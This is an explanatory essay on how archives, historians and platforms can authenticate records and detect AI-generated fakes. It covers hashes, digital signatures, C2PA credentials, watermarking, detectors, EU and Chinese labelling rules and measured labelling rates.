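Archivists keep the records of one office or family together, in the order their creator left them, because records from the same source help confirm one another. A genuine letter to a governor should fit with the letters filed around it, and the clerk's office may have kept a copy or noted it in a register. When a collection arrives, the archive writes down who delivered it and when, and later describes it in a catalogue. If the archive can name everyone who has held the letter since 1862, a forger has had few chances to insert a false one.

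An investigation that began at Britain's National Archives in 2005 uncovered 29 forged documents about the Second World War among genuine government files. The forgeries had real catalogue numbers and were held in the right archive, so a footnote citing them would have passed most checks. Forensic tests exposed them by showing, for example, that some of the letterheads came from a laser printer, which did not exist in the 1940s.

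The Hitler diaries of 1983 had the opposite weakness, because nobody could properly account for where they had been since the war. Index on Censorship's *History is being written by the AI victors* (2025) recalls that the historian Hugh Trevor-Roper believed they were genuine because there was so much material. Tests then found post-war materials in the paper and bindings. Volume is even weaker evidence of authenticity now that a language model can write enough to fill dozens of notebooks in a day.

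Both cases depended on physical evidence, most of which is lost in a scan. A scan keeps the words and the general look of the page, but not the paper's fibres, the chemistry of the ink or the dent a pen leaves. It often omits the back of the sheet and the neighbouring letters in the folder. Once somebody copies the image to a social network, the catalogue entry is usually lost too. The file may carry a date, but this is normally the date of the scan. Historians can still ask to see the original, but most readers will see only the file, so they need a way to tell whether it is the one the archive made.

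### Hashes and signatures

A computer stores any file as a long list of numbers. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from that list. The same file always gives the same hash, and a tiny change gives a completely different one. With the widely used SHA-256 method, the hash of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" starts with d7a8fbb3. Adding a full stop changes the start to ef537f25.

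Suppose an archive scans the clerk's letter of 1862, which warns that "the people will not sell their corn", and publishes the file's hash on its website. A reader finds a copy elsewhere in which somebody has changed "not" to "now". A simplified calculation, in which the file contains only those seven words, shows how the reader can detect the change.

1. Number the letters of the alphabet from 1 to 26. Multiply each letter's number by its position in the sentence, ignoring spaces, and add up the results. The original gives 5,504.
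2. Divide by 33 and keep the remainder, which is 26. The archive publishes 26 as the hash.
3. Do the same with the altered copy. The "w" in "now" raises the total to 5,552, and the remainder is 8. Since 8 is not 26, the copy differs from the archive's file.

The hash does not show which word changed, so the reader has to download the archive's scan and compare the two copies. A mismatch can also occur when the words are the same, because a website that compresses a picture to save space changes its hash.

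The toy hash has only 33 possible values, so about one altered file in 33 would match by luck, and a forger could easily adjust other letters to restore the total. SHA-256 has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, a number with 78 digits, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash.

This leaves one gap. Someone who can alter the scan may be able to alter the published hash too. A digital signature closes it with a pair of mathematically linked numbers called keys. The archive keeps the private key secret and publishes the other. In the toy version the private key is 7 and the public key is 3:

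signature = remainder of 26⁷ ÷ 33 = 5

check = remainder of 5³ ÷ 33 = 26

Anyone can do the second sum, get 26 and see that it matches the hash of the file. The altered copy has a hash of 8, so the signature doesn't match it, and a forger without the private key can't make a new signature that does. In common systems of this type, real keys have hundreds of digits, because anyone could work out the private key from numbers as small as these. A certificate from an organisation that checks identities links the public key to the archive.

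A valid signature therefore shows that the file has not changed since someone with the archive's key signed it. It does not show what happened before then. The clerk may have been wrong about the corn, or a forger may have written the letter in 1890 and slipped it into the box.

### Content Credentials

Content Credentials apply the same method to photographs, video and other media. The standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Adobe, Google, Microsoft and Meta. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the basic unit, the manifest, as a set of signed statements about a file's origin, edits and any AI involvement, tied to the file by cryptography.

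The device or software that makes or changes a file usually signs it. Leica's M11-P, released in October 2023, was the first consumer camera that could sign its own photographs. An editing program can then record that somebody cropped the picture, and an image generator can record that AI made its images. A reader can open the file in a tool that checks the signatures and displays the file's history.

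For a historian, a signing camera's credentials are rather like a custody record that can only begin when the photograph is taken. If an archive uses such a camera to photograph a 1944 print, the credentials document the new photograph but not the print's history over the previous eighty years. The camera can also sign a photograph of a fake displayed on a screen.

The credentials are easy to lose. A screenshot does not copy them, and most platforms discard them when a picture is uploaded. The picture then looks the same as one that never had credentials, so *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats credentials as evidence when they are present and draws no conclusion when they are absent. Losing its credentials does not make a photograph of a massacre any more likely to be fake.

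Even intact credentials have had serious faults. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) found in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, the first comprehensive independent security analysis of the system, that attackers could replace the date of signing without the checking tools detecting it. They also changed the location recorded in a photograph from Google's Pixel 10 Pro, which was possible because the standard leaves some parts of a file outside the signature's protection so that people can remove private details later. Someone could use a false place and date to present a picture of one war as evidence about another.

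Adam Horshack got a Nikon camera to sign an AI-generated image. Nikon cancelled the camera's certificate in November 2025, but months later Adobe's checking tool still showed the signature as valid, while another tool showed it as invalid. Neither showed the user that the certificate had been cancelled.

Archives have a further problem because certificates expire. An image from a trial by Arizona's Secretary of State passed the checks in January 2025 and failed them a year later, although the file had not changed. Archives keep records for centuries, so they would have to store proof that the signature was valid when they received the file, and sign it again as signing methods become outdated. Many archives already recalculate hashes at intervals and store copies in several places to detect damage.

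Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for journalism or legal evidence. One of them, Neal Krawetz, created SEAL, a competing method of signing files, so he stands to benefit if C2PA is discredited, but the group's examples are specific enough for others to repeat. The Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the standard incorporate some of the group's suggestions. Version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of the group's remaining concerns.

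### Watermarks in pictures and text

A watermark is part of the content itself, so it can survive when the credentials are lost. Google's SynthID is the best-known family of watermarks. *SynthID-Image* (2025), the company's paper on the version for pictures, describes how an encoder adds the mark after a model has generated the image. The encoder makes changes throughout the picture that are too slight for people to notice but form a pattern that a matching decoder can later recognise.

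Google designed its SynthID watermark to survive cropping, compression, filters and screenshots, according to *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026). Each of these edits still weakens it somewhat. Cropping removes some of the pattern, and compression discards fine detail that may carry part of it. Printing a picture and photographing the print adds new detail over the pattern. After enough editing, the decoder has too little evidence and must either guess or give no verdict. Developers have to choose how much evidence is enough.

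A test in September 2026 suggests that the mark survives ordinary uploading. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, posted AI-generated files to four social networks and downloaded them where they could. The platforms had removed most of the original signals, but the ones that Google's and OpenAI's own tools check for were still detectable. The test covered only 17 files, and nobody deliberately tried to remove the marks.

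Google opened its SynthID Detector to the public in October 2026. Rijo (2026) points out in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* that the tool covers four companies, so finding no mark can't show that a person made the picture. A forger can choose a generator that doesn't add one.

A positive result isn't certain either. Full Fact (2026) found that Google's tool labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said they were not. Google then updated the detector. The evidence of error relies partly on the politicians' word, and some phones use AI to touch up pictures without making this obvious, so some of the labels may have been right. Even a correct "edited" result can mislead. Someone could ask an AI tool to brighten a genuine photograph of an atrocity, which might add a mark, and then present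 the mark as proof of forgery.

Text is harder to watermark than a picture because a sentence has far less room for hidden changes. Anthropic announced in August 2026 that future Claude models would watermark their writing, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026). The method slightly influences which words the model chooses, without adding hidden characters. The mark does not identify the user or the conversation.

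In one simple watermarking scheme, which may differ from Anthropic's, a secret key randomly divides the vocabulary into two halves before each token, and the software nudges the model towards one half. Ordinary text uses the favoured half about 50% of the time. If marked text uses it 65% of the time, a 200-token passage will contain about 130 favoured tokens instead of 100. Fewer than one in 50,000 ordinary passages of that length would reach 130. A marked 20-token passage will contain about 13 favoured tokens instead of 10, but 13% of ordinary passages that short also contain at least 13. Uuk reports that Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU's code on marking AI content, expects watermarking to make writing worse only in very short texts, with the threshold set at 200 tokens, or about 150 words.

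Many historical letters are shorter than that. The mark could survive if a forger copied a long AI-written letter onto old paper by hand, because the words would stay the same, but rewording or translating the letter would weaken it. The mark can also appear in honest work. An AI translation of Setsuko's wartime diary might carry one, which would show that a model wrote the English, not that the diary is fake.

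### Judging from the content alone

Software can also look for signs of AI in a file that has neither credentials nor a watermark. Developers train these detectors on examples of AI-generated and human-made content to estimate which group a new file more closely resembles. Detectors don't require cooperation from the company that made the generator, so they could in principle catch a forger who avoids tools that add credentials or watermarks.

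Content detectors rely on resemblance to the examples they learned from, so they may fail when a new generator stops making the old mistakes. A signature check, by contrast, has a mathematical answer, and a watermark decoder looks for a pattern that somebody deliberately inserted. Historical photographs are probably a particularly hard case for content detectors, because grain, scratches, hand retouching and repeated copying make them unlike the modern pictures that most detectors learn from.

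Platforms also seem to consider embedded signals more reliable than other detection methods. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found that nine platforms mention using signals that AI tools embed, and that they describe other detection as a supplement. Pinterest, for example, has classifiers for pictures with no obvious markers. YouTube lets users remove a label that its internal detector applied, but not one based on stronger signals.

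People can also fail to spot AI-generated content. In a study by Rijsbosch and colleagues, three team members closely examined 500 posts for signs of AI. Five of the posts they classed as unclear or showing no such signs carried a platform's AI label. The labels could be wrong, but the researchers suspect that they missed the most sophisticated fakes.

### The law in Europe and China

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to put machine-readable marks on the images, audio, video and text it produces. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must label it visibly. The rules took effect on 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market had until 2 December to add the machine-readable marks. A large company that fails to add them can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to *New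 AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026).

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. Experts drafted it with the help of more than 187 participants, and the Commission published it in June 2026. According to the European Commission (2026), it had 266 signatories by 18 November, of which 103 had signed the section on marking. They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

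Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2026, the law's definition of a deepfake covers depictions of things that "could have plausibly existed in reality". A realistic picture of "Hank", the invented violinist at Auschwitz, should therefore count. A content farm that posts it for money would have to label it, but someone acting in a purely personal capacity would not. The law also doesn't require marking for AI that only assists with standard editing, so an archive that cleans up a scan can't assume that the software will mark the result.

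China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated and Synthetic Content came into force on 1 September 2025. They require a visible or audible label on content that could confuse the public, and a hidden label in the file's metadata that identifies the provider. If a platform finds the hidden label in an upload, it must tell users that the content is AI-generated. If it finds no hidden label but the uploader says AI was involved, it must label the content as possibly AI-generated. If it only detects traces of AI, it must label the content as suspected AI-generated. The rules ban removing or forging labels.

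China thus makes platforms responsible for checking. In the EU, a separate law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms to reduce serious risks and mentions labels as one way to do so. The Chinese system may catch more fakes, but under its third category, platforms could also put a damaging label on a genuine old photograph that software has misjudged.

### How often labels appear

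In October 2025 Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, posted 516 items of AI-generated content on five platforms, which correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Later tests found higher rates on most platforms:

| Platform | Indicator, March 2026 | Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% | 82% |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
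| TikTok | About 33% | 59% |
| X | Not tested | 41% |
| YouTube | About 50% | 63% |

The two columns are only roughly comparable. Indicator posted more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Rijsbosch and colleagues used ten AI tools but made only 17 files, and could post eight of them to YouTube. Instagram's increase is too large to dismiss, though its exact size is uncertain. Across all four platforms, 36 of the 59 uploads in September received a label.

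A platform can fail to recognise an AI-generated image simply because it doesn't check the image's metadata. Images from Meta's generator carried a metadata field defined by the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for the news industry. Instagram recognised some of them, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube recognised none. IPTC takes this as a sign that those three platforms weren't checking the field.

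The results were worse for content that other people had posted. Rijsbosch and colleagues searched for words such as "war" and "flood" and found 43 deepfakes in a sample of 400 posts. Only 14 (33%) had a platform label. Some of the deepfakes showed invented scenes of war, which could mislead historians as well as today's viewers.

Article 50 binds the makers and professional users of AI, not the platforms, so these rates do not measure compliance with it. A better test of the makers is whether they provide a way to check their output. In August 2026, in the first weeks of the new rules, Indicator and WITNESS, a human rights organisation, examined thirteen companies and found that seven had no dedicated public detector. Only one of the other six had a tool that recognised every image its own generator had made. By late September, 15 of the 17 files in Rijsbosch and colleagues' study carried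 a machine-readable signal. There seems to be no audit yet from after the December deadline, and none of these studies tests how platforms inside China follow the Chinese rules.

### What archives and memorials propose

Labels identify some fakes, but they don't help people find genuine records. In its 2024 report on AI and the Holocaust, UNESCO asks museums, archives and memorials to keep digitising and expanding their collections, and to work with technology companies on training models. According to The Art Newspaper, UNESCO also wants these institutions to explain the sensitivities and risks of using the material. It asks developers to consult survivors, their descendants and historians.

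Digitising more documents would fill some of the gaps that leave room for false accounts, but it would not guarantee that readers see the documents. In Politik & Kultur, Makhortykh writes that search engines do not necessarily put memorials' pages first, and that chatbots answer people's questions without sending them to other sites. In a 2025 survey with 1,000 respondents per country, 18.6% of Americans and 12.7% of Germans said they had used chatbots to learn about the Holocaust. Makhortykh wants better safeguards from developers, new regulation and new ways of teaching people to judge historical evidence.

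Making a trusted collection available for retrieval is probably more useful than adding it to the training text, because an answer can then show the archive's name and catalogue number, and perhaps a signed scan. The archive could also correct a mistake in the catalogue without waiting for a new model.

Archives increasingly use AI, so they need to record what it does. The Arolsen Archives, which hold documents on 17.5 million victims of Nazi persecution, use AI to search and cross-check millions of documents. Archival researchers call information about how a record was processed "paradata". For an AI transcription, this could include the model and its version, the instructions, the date, the hash of the scan and the name of the person who corrected the text.

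The safest practice is to keep the unedited scan and every version of the transcription, with a list of the changes between them. With these records, a later historian could see which figures GPT-6.2 Astra had changed when it checked the merchant's daybook.

### Genuine records that nobody has signed

The strongest objection to these methods is that rich institutions will sign their collections while everyone else's records fall under suspicion. A village museum with one volunteer may not be able to afford the cameras, certificates and specialists that a national library can. Romila Thapar, a historian of ancient India, told Index on Censorship that excavation could become absurdly expensive if archaeologists had to prove that every object was real. According to the same article, communities without digitised records could be erased further.

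Signatures also favour whoever controls the official record. The Singaporean historian Thum Ping Tjin told Index on Censorship that governments in Southeast Asia have long used their resources to censor and fabricate history. A state archive could remove a page from a file, scan the rest and sign it. The signature would still be valid, and a survivor's unsigned copy of the missing page would look less official than the signed file.

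The basic tools cost little. Free software calculates a hash in seconds on an ordinary laptop. A village museum could send its list of hashes to a university and print it in the local newspaper, which would make later tampering easy to detect. Scanning, storage and staff time are expensive, so larger archives and governments would need to pay for them if they want the system to be fair. Copies should go to at least two institutions that don't answer to the same authority.

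Almost everything in the world's archives predates digital signatures, so distrusting digitally unsigned records would mean rejecting nearly all historical records. Peter Frankopan, a historian at Oxford, told Index on Censorship that forgery is as old as writing and that historians need the right skills and questions. Custody, handwriting, paper and independent witnesses remain the main evidence that old records are authentic.

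Older copies can also help. If a photograph appears in a book printed in 1961 or on a microfilm from the 1980s, generative AI cannot have made it, though somebody could still have staged or retouched it. A family that finds a print in an attic may have no such copy. It can still keep the print, write down who owned it and where it has been, and have an archive scan it and publish the hash. The hash will prove that the picture existed by the date it was published, but not what happened to the print before the scan. No AI system built after that date can have made the picture.
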